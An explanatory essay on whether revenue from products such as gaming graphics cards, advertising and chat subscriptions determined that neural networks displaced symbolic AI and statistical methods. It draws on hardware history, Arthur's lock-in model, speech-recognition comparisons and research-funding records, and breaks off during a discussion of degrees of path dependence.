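# How Revenue from Interim Products Shaped Which Kinds of AI Were Built

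## What it means for revenue to steer a technology

An interim product is one that a company sells before its research reaches the long-term goal, and the income helps pay for the rest of the work. Artificial intelligence has had several. Video-game players bought the graphics cards on which researchers later trained neural networks. Advertisers paid the search and social-media companies that went on to run some of the largest AI laboratories. Since 2023, subscribers have paid for chat assistants, and companies now also pay for agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and act through software or machines with little supervision.

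Over the same decades, the main approach to AI changed. Most AI researchers in the 1970s wrote rules and logical statements by hand, and most now train neural networks on data. Revenue from products may have determined which approach won, or it may only have brought forward a result that researchers would have reached anyway. The difference matters today because, if revenue determined the approach once, the products that sell best now may be determining the next one.

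### Funding and selecting

Suppose a teenager works Saturdays in a café and spends her wages on violin lessons. The job funds the violin, but she would still play it if she worked in a bakery for the same pay, and without a job she might have started two years later. If she instead works in a piano shop for the same pay, and takes up the piano because the owner lets staff practise after closing, the job has determined which instrument she plays.

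In AI, the outcome that revenue might steer is the paradigm, a broad approach with its own methods, tools and trained people. Revenue funds a paradigm by paying for the work, and it also selects the paradigm if the same amount of money from a different source would have led to a different one. The amount alone therefore cannot show whether revenue selected a paradigm.

Nobody can rerun the history of computing with different sources of money. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available machines have often determined which research ideas succeed, but concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The usable evidence is therefore indirect and comes from cases where the same money reached rival methods, or where one method advanced without that money.

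### The paradigms that competed

*Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) divides AI into a symbolic paradigm and a brain-inspired one that learns from data. Statistical methods should be included too, because they were the main rivals of neural networks among systems that learn in the 1990s and 2000s. Each approach needs a different kind of computation, which determines which chips suit it.

**Symbolic AI** stores knowledge as explicit rules and logical statements and draws conclusions from them. Its main commercial form in the 1980s was the expert system, which holds a list of if-then rules and a working memory of facts. *Parallel Processing and Expert Systems* (Lau and Yan, 1991), a survey for NASA, describes how the common rule-based kind runs. The program matches all its rules against the facts, picks one that applies and carries it out. This changes the facts, and the program repeats the cycle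 until no rule applies. Matching took about 90 per cent of the processing time.

This work involves comparing symbols and following pointers around memory, with much less arithmetic than most scientific computing. Companies such as Symbolics and Xerox sold special computers for it, called Lisp machines after the programming language Lisp. Symbolics' machines added a few bits to each word of memory to record its data type. Spreading the work over many processors helped less than engineers had hoped. Lau and Yan found that in many cases the degree of parallelism stayed below ten, partly because few rules apply in any one situation and each requires little computation.

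**Support vector machines** learn to sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Training gives each example i a weight αᵢ and solves a quadratic program:

maximise Σαᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σyᵢαᵢ = 0.

Here yᵢ is the class label, +1 or −1, and Qᵢⱼ is the similarity of examples i and j multiplied by their two labels. The constant C limits how much any single example can influence the boundary. Only the support vectors, the examples whose final weight is above zero, determine the boundary. Most of the computation goes into the similarities, and their number grows with the square of the number of examples. One dataset used in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors* (Catanzaro, Sundaram and Keutzer, 2008) had 561,012 examples, so a full table of similarities would have held about 315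 billion entries. The program computed rows as it needed them.

**Graphical models** represent a problem as a network of uncertain quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with links showing how they depend on each other. The user enters the known quantities and asks for the probabilities of the others. *Getting started in probabilistic graphical models* (2007) notes that exact answers are available only for special families of models. For the others, one common method is sampling, in which the program redraws one quantity at a time, given the current values of the others, until the draws approximate the right probabilities. Each draw depends on earlier ones, and the pattern of memory access depends on the structure of the particular network.

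**Neural networks** pass data through layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of adjustable weights W, adds an offset b and applies a simple function f, giving f(Wx + b). Training compares the final output with the desired one, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, the same small operation repeated over large tables of numbers. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured this in one layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Matrix multiplication made up 99.8 per cent of the arithmetic but only 61 per cent of the running time, because the remaining operations spend most of their time moving data.

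A GPU, or graphics processing unit, performs many simple calculations at once, which is what drawing a game scene requires. An ordinary central processor handles complicated sequences of instructions well, but its data must pass through a single channel to memory. Large matrix multiplications suit the GPU. In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a machine with a modern NVIDIA GPU to profile systems that combine neural networks with logic and probability. Matrix multiplication reached 96.8 per cent of the available compute throughput, while logical operations reached 14.7 per cent and two kinds of probabilistic calculation reached 35.0 and 31.1 per cent.

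These figures come from a recent chip whose maker already had many deep-learning customers, so they partly reflect what buyers had asked for. They do not show that logic is inherently slow. Wan and colleagues also designed a co-processor for logical and probabilistic work, and reported that it ran their test tasks 12 to 50 times faster than desktop and small embedded GPUs.

By 2008, gaming hardware was also speeding up support vector machines, a rival of neural networks. Catanzaro and colleagues trained them on an NVIDIA GeForce 8800 GTX, a card on general sale, 9 to 35 times faster than a standard program did on an ordinary processor. Some of that gain may be due to better programming. When the researchers used trained machines to classify new data, the card was 81 to 138 times faster than the standard program but only 5 to 24 times faster than a processor version they had written themselves,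 which is still a large advantage. Money from games had produced a chip that favoured methods heavy in regular arithmetic over methods heavy in rules, and support vector machines were among the methods that benefited. If gaming revenue favoured deep learning over support vector machines, the reason cannot be that the chip could run only deep learning.

### Where the money came from

The table lists the revenue streams in the order they became important to AI. The dates are rough, and some of the products are older than their dates. Amazon, for example, was recommending books in the 1990s.

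| Revenue stream | Rough dates | Who earned the money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPUs | Late 1990s onward | NVIDIA; ATI, which AMD bought in 2006 | People who play video games |
| Search advertising | 2000 onward | Mainly Google; also Baidu and Microsoft | Advertisers |
| Recommendation feeds | About 2010 onward | Facebook (now Meta), Google's YouTube, ByteDance | Mostly advertisers |
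| Chat subscriptions | 2023 onward | OpenAI, followed by Anthropic, Google and others | Individuals and employers |
| Paid agents | 2025 onward | Anthropic, OpenAI and software firms that build on their models | Mostly companies and software developers |

Gaming differs from the other revenue sources on the list because the companies that sold graphics cards to players were not trying to build AI with the proceeds. Researchers first bought the cards much as any other customer would. Google and Meta, by contrast, spent advertising income on their own laboratories, where managers could see both the product and the research. NVIDIA was built on gaming, but gaming is now a small part of its business. In its 2026 fiscal year, the company took $16 billion from gaming and $193.7 billion from data centres, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reports a truly astonishing $193.7 billion in annual data center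 revenue*.

### Four ways revenue acts on research

Revenue **pays for computing power**. A company with a profitable product can buy more chips and electricity for its researchers. This link is visible in the accounts of the main supplier, NVIDIA (2026), which reports sales to public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies as a separate category. Although a computer will run any program, this spending most helps methods that keep improving as computation grows. An approach limited by how fast experts can write rules gains little from a larger machine.

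Revenue also **creates hardware** that would not otherwise exist. By the estimate Hooker cites, a new generation of chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, and to justify the expense, makers need a use that will last more than three years. A mass market meets that condition, but a small research community usually does not. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, NVIDIA credits demand for 3D graphics and the scale of the gaming market for its move into scientific computing and AI. The company wrote this account of its own past for investors, but Catanzaro and colleagues gave the same explanation in 2008, writing that graphics chips were common and fairly cheap because they still served the gaming industry. Of the four channels, this one leads most plainly to selecting, because every chip design performs some calculations more efficiently than others.

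A product that people use every day supplies data and feedback. A search engine records which result a person clicked, a feed records how long someone watched, and a chat service collects ratings and complaints. A learning system can train on these records directly, whereas the owner of an expert system has to employ someone to read them and write new rules. The records also reflect how the product measures success, so a network trained on viewing time learns what holds attention, which is not the same as what viewers would say they value.

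Finally, revenue **sets what managers prioritise**. They move staff to the projects that sell and choose targets that suit the product, such as answering within a fraction of a second. This influence is the hardest to document because companies seldom disclose the projects they declined to start. It can also operate within a paradigm, by favouring one kind of neural network over another.

A single source of revenue can fund research in general and also favour some methods over others. For example, advertising money might have bought computers that any method could use, while the click records that came with it favoured methods that learn from data.

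### Path dependence and lock-in

If revenue did select a paradigm, the order of events would matter. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on the merits of the options. Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which each user would lose more than they gain by switching to a rival technology, even if the rival would be better for everyone. A researcher who switches alone gives up familiar software and colleagues who can help, and gets little in return until others follow.

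Something similar has already happened in AI, when the symbolic approach had the advantage. Until the mid-1990s the field strongly favoured the languages Lisp and Prolog, and teachers expected students to master at least one of them. Both languages handled logical expressions well but made neural networks awkward to write. Hooker treats this as part of the hardware lottery, her name for an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software. The symbolic approach still lost its lead, so tools and habits of this kind can hold an alternative back for a long time without stopping it permanently.

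### Tools, augmentation and agents

Revenue may also influence the form in which companies sell AI, whatever the underlying paradigm. A single programming task, such as fixing an online shop that charges some customers sales tax twice, can take three forms.

**Tool AI** answers or advises and leaves every action to a person. A programmer using it pastes the faulty code into a chat window, and the system replies that two parts of the program both add the tax and suggests removing one. The programmer decides whether that is right, makes the change, tests it and releases it.

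**Augmentation** means using AI to increase what a worker can do while keeping the worker in the task. Here the programmer might use an editor that proposes the next lines of code and drafts a test for the double charge. The programmer accepts some proposals, rewrites others and finishes sooner.

With an **agent**, someone forwards the customer's complaint and asks for a fix. The system searches the code, reproduces the bug, edits the program and runs the tests. If a test fails, it tries something else. A person may approve the result at the end, or just find that the bug is gone.

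The categories overlap because "tool" and "agent" describe who takes the actions, while "augmentation" describes the effect on the worker. The chat window in the example also augments the programmer. An agent can augment a programmer who hands it small jobs and checks each one, or replace that programmer if the shop sends complaints straight to the agent. Sales of products labelled "agents" therefore do not by themselves show how much work has moved from people to AI.

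Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. Both kinds of program first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given their data. A tool then displays the calculation for a person to consider, as Google Maps displays a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate these steps, and so can choose to build the tool version.

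The separation is less clear in current systems, because laboratories train models specifically to carry out long tasks. But a chat assistant and an agent can still run on the same neural network and the same chips. A company that wants to move from selling advice to selling finished work can keep its paradigm, its hardware and most of its staff, so revenue can drive that change far more easily than it could have moved the field from rules to neural networks.

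## The case that product revenue and hardware decided the winner

Moving AI research from rules to neural networks meant replacing programming languages, skills and eventually chips. Two arguments support the case that product revenue decided this change. The first, from economics, is that a technology that gets ahead early can win whatever its merits. The second, from the history of computing, is that neural networks made limited headway until video-game players had paid for a chip that suited the networks.

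### How an early lead becomes permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), gives the reasoning in detail.

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each must choose one technology and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Every adoption brings experience that goes into later versions, so it raises the payoff for whoever chooses that technology next. If A already has m adopters and B has n, a person who prefers A receives:

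from A: a + rm

from B: b + rn

Here a is larger than b, and r is the gain from each earlier adoption. This person abandons A when b + rn is greater than a + rm. Rearranging gives the lead that B needs:

n − m > (a − b)/r

With a = 10, b = 8 and r = 0.1, the threshold is a lead of 2/0.1, or 20, adopters for B. If B has 30 adopters and A has 10, both are worth 11 to the person, who is indifferent. If B has 31, it is worth 11.1 and the person chooses B. Those who preferred B were already choosing it, so from then on everyone chooses B and its lead can only grow.

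Until one side reaches that point, the lead moves up and down like a running tally of coin tosses. If B's supporters prefer it as strongly as A's supporters prefer A, each technology has an even chance of winning, and it takes 441 adoptions on average for one of them to get 21 ahead. An observer who knows every payoff can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. A technology is more likely to win if its supporters prefer it more strongly. If B's supporters value B at 9 and A at 8, A needs a lead of 11 while B still needs 21, and A's chance of winning rises to about two in three.

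The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, and technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 8 but gains 0.2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 30 adoptions, A is worth 13. B would have been worth 14 if the same 30 people had chosen it, but since nobody has, it is still worth 8, and the next person chooses A too.

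Arthur therefore warned against concluding that a technology was superior because it came to dominate. His main example was the car. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive advantage over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and steam never recovered. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. Arthur added that such engineering claims call for caution.

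The model depends on the strong assumptions that people cannot wait to see which technology wins, that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and that the gains from adoption continue indefinitely. If the gains level off, the two technologies may share the market.

### Revenue as an accidental subsidy

Arthur wrote about cars, railways and typewriters, but his model applies fairly easily to AI, where an adopter is a research group or company that chooses a paradigm. Each adoption adds software, trained people and published results, which make the same choice easier for the next group.

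Suppose, with the same invented payoffs, that 60 groups use symbolic AI and 10 use neural networks. A group that naturally prefers neural networks gets 10 + 1 = 11 from them and 8 + 6 = 14 from symbolic AI, so it chooses symbolic AI. If a funder offers a benefit worth 1 to every group that uses neural networks, that choice stays the same. A benefit worth 4 is enough to make groups that naturally prefer neural networks choose them, but it takes more than 7 to persuade those that naturally prefer symbolic AI.

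Arthur drew the same lesson for governments that want to keep two technologies in balance. A small subsidy to the weaker one fails, and a large one drives out the leader. On the revenue argument, gamers' spending on graphics cards was a large, unintended subsidy to neural networks. This can explain both why symbolic AI led for so long and why it eventually fell behind, whereas lock-in alone explains only the long lead.

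### Decades without suitable chips

The historical evidence for such a shift comes mainly from Hooker. Backpropagation trains a network by working backwards from its error. By her account, researchers invented it in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. Deep convolutional networks, which search an image for small patterns and combine them into larger ones, date from 1982, and researchers trained them with backpropagation in 1989. Hooker estimates that the field took three more decades to widely accept deep networks as a promising direction.

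She attributes much of this gap to ordinary processors. Training a network with many layers requires constantly fetching weights and intermediate results from memory, and the processors' single channel to memory was too slow. *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a collection of essays from the early 1980s, had already argued that neural networks would need massively parallel hardware.

Engineers built special chips for neural networks, including the Analog Neural Network Chip of 1991 and the later HipNet-1. Hooker calls them promising but short-lived. Each revision needed new custom silicon, and without a consumer market there were too few buyers to cover the cost. General-purpose processors were also improving so fast that a customer could often match a special chip's performance by waiting for the next ordinary one.

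Graphics cards did not face this problem, because players kept buying new ones whether or not any AI researcher did. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

### Symbolic AI had machines of its own

Companies did build and sell hardware for symbolic AI. Hooker links the long popularity of symbolic methods to how well they suited existing machines and programming languages, but the fit was far from perfect. In the 1970s, AI researchers' Lisp programs were outgrowing ordinary computers. On the PDP-10, one of the better machines for Lisp at the time, a pointer to a list had 18 bits, so a program could reach only 262,144 memory locations.

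Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) responded by designing a Lisp machine called the CADR. In *Symbolics, Inc*, a case study of the company that led this market, Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues compare how the PDP-10 and the CADR stored a short program for calculating factorials. The program took 16 instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and 10 instructions and 160 bits on the CADR.

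Symbolics and a rival, Lisp Machines Inc., were both founded in 1980 to sell computers based on the MIT design. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a thesis on the AI companies of the period, puts the market for Lisp machines at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986, when Symbolics had 58 per cent of it. Sales of expert systems reached $74 million in 1985, and a 1986 forecast put them at $800 million by 1990. Forecasts for the whole AI market in 1990 ran from $2 billion to $12 billion, but actual revenue was around $400 million.

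The hardware business collapsed first. Symbolics earned $101.6 million from products in fiscal 1986, $82.1 million in 1987 and $55.6 million in 1988. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993. Phillips attributes the collapse partly to the falling cost of general-purpose computers. A Sun Microsystems workstation with Lisp software was less productive than a Symbolics machine but cost about half as much. Symbolics had cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years and was still losing customers.

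Public money did not create a lasting market for specialised machines either. The Star Wars missile-defence programme had led DARPA, the US military's research agency, to fund many expert-system projects, and Graylin and colleagues note that many of these used Symbolics machines. Part of the fall in Symbolics' sales coincided with the end of the programme.

Japan's government, companies and universities began the Fifth Generation Project in 1981 to make AI a reality by 1992. Hooker describes its hardware as designed for logic programming and poorly suited to neural networks. The project alarmed American and British researchers and helped raise money for AI in both countries, but it did not achieve all its goals. The explanations Phillips collects include inflated expectations and a lack of enthusiasm among the project's researchers.

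The Connection Machine of 1985, also a massively parallel computer, came closer to the idea behind the GPU. Danny Hillis of MIT's AI laboratory founded its maker, Thinking Machines, which depended on DARPA in its early years and filed for bankruptcy in 1994, after that funding had dried up. Hooker puts the Connection Machine among the computers that favoured logic programming, so it differed from a GPU in more than its lack of customers. Still, the bankruptcy supports her point that a parallel computer needs many buyers who will keep paying for new versions.

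The makers of all these machines depended heavily on research budgets or interest in AI, so they suffered when either declined. A company that sold graphics cards to gamers did not have that weakness.

Graylin and colleagues explain what happened to Symbolics differently, mostly blaming its management. The founders and staff they interviewed disagreed about whether it was an AI company, a workstation company or a software company, and the research department pursued whatever interested it. The founders might have failed even with a larger market.

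The bigger problem for the hardware argument is that symbolic AI stopped needing Lisp machines. Its programs moved to workstations and personal computers, and by 1999 an ordinary DEC Alpha could emulate a Symbolics machine at about the speed of the original chips. A shortage of suitable hardware therefore cannot explain why symbolic AI declined after the 1980s.

The revenue argument is somewhat stronger, because disappointed customers did stop buying. But Phillips traces much of their disappointment to the product. Expert systems needed so much customisation and hand-entered knowledge that suppliers became consultants, who could increase their income only by hiring more people. Companies also struggled to connect Lisp programs to their existing databases, and put few of the systems into use. In Arthur's terms, the gains from further adoption may have levelled off. When that happens, a leading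 technology can lose ground even if nobody subsidises its rival.

### Capsule networks

Once neural networks became profitable, chipmakers began to design for them, which may have disadvantaged newer ideas. The best-documented example is capsule networks, an alternative way to recognise images. A standard convolutional network can have trouble when an object appears at an unfamiliar angle, or when the spatial arrangement of its parts matters. Capsule networks are designed to correct this with an extra step called routing by agreement. Each unit in one layer predicts the outputs of units in the next layer, and sends its output mainly to those whose outputs agree with its predictions.

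Barham and Isard (2019) tried to run such networks and reported in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that the basic operations worked reasonably well on ordinary processors but poorly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Nearly all machine-learning research used these two kinds of chip, so the poor performance was a serious handicap.

Much of the trouble came from the software. Engineers make such chips run fast by hand-tuning a small number of routines called kernels. A researcher whose idea does not fit an existing kernel can use a compiler to generate a new one. When Barham and Isard tested this on an ordinary convolution, one result was still eight times slower than the best available code after an hour of searching. Another attempt beat a hand-tuned program after about 17 minutes, but a complete model may contain many kernels.

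The easiest solution was to build the capsule operations from existing kernels. This was the fastest option they tried, but it moved about a hundred times more data through memory than the calculation required. They concluded that researchers face a sudden drop in speed when they try a computation that nobody has previously considered important.

This is good evidence that commercial hardware and its software can make an unusual idea harder to test, but weaker evidence that they held back a better one. In *Are capsules a good idea?* (2020), a blog post from the Oxford machine-learning group OATML, a researcher who built a probabilistic version of capsule networks reported conceptual problems with the approach itself. Capsule networks are also a kind of neural network, so their difficulties cannot explain why neural networks beat symbolic AI or support vector machines.

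### How a field commits itself

A successful method attracts research effort and software as well as chips. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that once researchers commit to one type of model, they also change the conditions under which they judge its rivals. When a neural network does badly at logical or causal reasoning, its supporters tend to improve the network or collect more data, even where another type of model already does the job better. Their employers, including Facebook and Google, also developed free software that made neural networks much easier to build.

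Dotan and Milli's main example is ImageNet, an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. PASCAL VOC, an older and better-established contest, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,461,406 images. In 2012 a deep network won ImageNet with an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about ten percentage points below the runner-up. Deep networks from another laboratory had won four computer-vision contests in the previous 16 months, but those wins had far less effect on the field.

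Dotan and Milli conclude that ImageNet both revealed the better method and led researchers to compare methods where data and computing power were plentiful, which is where deep networks perform best. Support vector machines and graphical models can often do better with small datasets.

The test was therefore not neutral, although the ability to learn from a million pictures is a real advantage. Its value depends on who can supply the pictures and the computing power. By the 2010s, companies with popular online products could supply both, so the new standard suited the organisations with the most money to spend on research.

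*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes the resulting disadvantages of switching. A researcher who developed a rival to neural networks for recognising images would give up familiar software and colleagues and have little practical experience to draw on. Reviewers and funders would compare the early results with those of a method that thousands of people had spent years refining. Each further year of work on neural networks makes them a safer choice for the next project, much as each adoption of a technology does in Arthur's model.

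Some evidence suggests that this kind of attention distorts comparisons. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, overtook convolutional networks on many image tasks. But convolutional networks became competitive again on large image datasets when researchers gave them some of the same engineering improvements. Part of transformers' apparent advantage had come from the extra work people put into them.

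Fishman and Hancox-Li also discuss two energy-saving features of biological brains that most artificial networks lack. Real neurons communicate in brief spikes and respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed artificial versions since the 1990s, but these are hard to run on standard chips, which Fishman and Hancox-Li consider a large part of why few people use them.

Real neurons also transform incoming signals separately before adding them together. Programmers could often copy this by changing a single line of code, but few have. Unsuitable hardware can explain why researchers neglected spikes, but not why they neglected such a simple change. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute that to researchers being more interested in what already works than in making AI resemble the brain.

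### Delay or defeat

The evidence is strongest on timing. Hooker's central example is deep learning, which lacked suitable hardware for decades and then won. This supports the view that gaming revenue made it win sooner, but researchers might still have reached the same result later on other chips. Hooker often describes the effect as one of timing too, writing that the fit between hardware, software and algorithms strongly influenced the speed of paradigm shifts.

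To show that revenue also selected the winner, one would need to find a method that failed for lack of suitable chips and would otherwise have beaten deep learning. Such a method would be very hard to recognise, because nobody would have developed it far enough to show what it could do. Hooker concedes this and adds that there are few cases to learn from. Arthur's model shows that an inferior technology can win, but it gives no way to tell from the victory alone whether one did.

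Fishman and Hancox-Li see only one way to find out, which is to invest similar amounts of time and energy in the alternatives.

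## The case that deep learning won on merit and public money

People who think deep learning won on merit point out that, in several areas of AI, the losing methods had received far more effort than the ones that beat them. They add that governments and private patrons supported neural networks long before the networks earned any money. On this view, deep learning would have succeeded without product revenue, though later.

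### Cheap computation from any source

The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

This happens because research projects are short compared with the time it takes for computation to become much cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys twice as much by the end of a two-year project, but about 1,000 times as much after 20 years. Within a single project, researchers can therefore improve a program fastest by building in what people know about the problem. This works at first, but the gains level off because the world is too complicated to write down. Meanwhile, computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods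 that can use more of it catch up.

Sutton's examples begin well before researchers trained neural networks on graphics cards. In a speech-recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more computation beat programs that relied on hand-coded knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In 1997 a chess program defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through enormous numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about 20 years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves.

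Sutton does not discuss who made computation cheap, and his argument does not depend on it. If nobody had bought graphics cards for games, demand for office computers, phones or scientific machines would still have lowered the price of computation, and learning methods would still have benefited, perhaps some years later.

This explains the decline of symbolic AI well, because more computing power could not replace the experts who wrote its rules. It explains less well why neural networks beat support vector machines and graphical models, which also learn from data. Explaining that requires comparing the methods on the same task.

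### Speech recognition, 2009 to 2012

Speech recognition provides an unusually clean comparison. Most recognisers at the time combined two statistical methods, a pairing researchers had refined for decades. A hidden Markov model treated speech as a sequence of states, each a piece of a speech sound, and allowed for people talking at different speeds. A Gaussian mixture model measured how well each short slice of the recording fitted each state by comparing it with a set of bell-shaped distributions.

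*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) brought together results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The researchers kept the hidden Markov model and replaced only the Gaussian mixture with a deep network. The table gives the percentage of words each system got wrong, except for Bing, which is measured by the percentage of sentences.

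| Task | Hours of speech used to train the network | Error with Gaussian mixture | Error with deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone conversations) | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 |

In most rows, both methods learned from the same amount of speech. For Google voice input, the older system learned from much more and still did worse. On Switchboard, a Gaussian system needed 2,000 hours of speech and several passes over each recording to reach an error rate of 18.6 per cent. The network matched that with less than a sixth of the data.

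The Switchboard experiments also indicate why earlier neural networks had not taken over. A network with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) made more errors than the Gaussian system when it received a single slice of sound at a time. Adding five slices on each side reduced its error rate to 25.7 per cent. A network with seven hidden layers and the same number of weights got 19.6 per cent before some further adjustments, so depth made a large difference even without more weights.

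The early evidence was weaker. In 2009 deep networks beat the best published results on TIMIT, a small collection of recorded sentences, but at about the same time another group improved results by a similar amount by refining the older approach. Even by 2012 the best network in the review had an error rate of 20.5 per cent on TIMIT, compared with 21.7 per cent for the best Gaussian system.

Microsoft, Google and IBM ran the later tests. They had spent years tuning Gaussian systems and had no large neural-network business to protect. Their income paid for work on both methods, and their products supplied some of the recordings. The companies' own researchers found that neural networks performed better, and the first of these results came three years before a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

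### Money that did not come from AI products

Neural-network research needed support until it could produce such results. Geoffrey Hinton had moved from the United States to the University of Toronto, and in 1987 he became a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024) describes how CIFAR and Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council supported this work when many researchers doubted neural networks and funding repeatedly dried up.

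In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on how brains learn and how to build computers that learn in similar ways. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks in the United States, was an early member. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, CIFAR's research programmes get most of their money from the federal and provincial governments and the rest from individuals, companies and foundations.

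Sandusky wrote the article for CIFAR, which has an interest in taking credit. Even so, Canadian support for Hinton began 22 years before the first speech results and did not depend on selling anything.

American public money helped with the software. CUDA, which NVIDIA introduced in 2006, lets programmers use its graphics cards for general calculations. It grew out of research on stream programming, in which a programmer writes one small routine and applies it to every item in a long sequence of data, so that a chip can process many items at once. Bill Dally worked on this research and later became NVIDIA's chief scientist. His account to the US National Science Board, *Government, University, & Industry Cooperation* (2025), lists DARPA as the funder of stream processing in 1997. In 2001 the US Department of Energy funded the next stage, a streaming supercomputer project that included the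 programming language Brook. Ian Buck, who worked on Brook as a student, joined NVIDIA in 2004.

Dally was arguing for federal research funding, and the timeline makes the money look more public than it was. Stanford University Graphics Lab's *Sponsors* lists IBM, Sony, ATI and NVIDIA alongside DARPA and the Department of Energy as funders of the version of Brook for graphics cards. Buck also held an NVIDIA fellowship. So companies that sold hardware to gamers were already paying for part of the work.

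The DARPA research also led to a working prototype of a separate stream processor, which a start-up called Stream Processors Inc. turned into a product, according to an award summary on Inknowvation, a database of small-business research grants. Public money could evidently produce a parallel chip without help from gamers. It was harder to sell enough chips to pay for the next generation, and the makers of Lisp machines had found that difficult with their own products.

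Private patrons became important in the 2010s. Business Insider reported that DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, got about $2.25 million from the investor Peter Thiel. When Google bought the company for around $600 million in January 2014, Thiel's investment firm owned more than a quarter of the shares, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also invested. He objected to the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* because his fund had joined only in later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent. These investors hoped for a profit, but their funding did not depend on DeepMind selling a product.

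OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit. It raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024). In 2018 it hoped to raise $100 million and received just under $50 million. The main donors that year included Gabe Newell of the video game company Valve and foundations linked to Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn and Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Some of this money came indirectly from product revenue, but donors who became rich from games or social networks did not need OpenAI to improve those products.

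Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI expected to need. OpenAI later wrote that training a program to play the video game Dota in 2017 convinced its leaders that they would need billions of dollars for computing. Musk agreed about the scale, writing, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," in an email quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The non-profit's tax filings show expenses of $51 million in 2018 (Fortune, 2026). In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company.

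Canadian funding for Hinton's work is better evidence that deep learning won on merit than its adoption by OpenAI or DeepMind. OpenAI's founders chose deep learning after it had won ImageNet, and DeepMind started when graphics cards were already speeding up neural networks. Hinton's Canadian funders backed the approach long before a suitable chip was on sale.

### Three degrees of path dependence

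Arthur's model, in which an early lead can make an inferior technology win, has prominent critics. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices often have lasting effects. The two economists ask whether the result was a mistake that people could have avoided, and distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but no alternative would have been better. Someone who parts their hair on the left as a child may do so for life, and lose nothing by it.
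- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time.
- **Third degree:** people knew enough to see that an alternative was better, and had a workable way to reach it, but did not.

Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure. Their main target was the economic historian Paul David's argument that the standard QWERTY keyboard survived because typists learned the layout employers had, and employers bought the layout typists knew. A rival layout by August Dvorak was supposedly much faster. The Library of Congress (2023) describes a US Navy test that reported a 74 per cent increase in production after training. Dvorak was serving in the Navy as an efficiency expert at the time.

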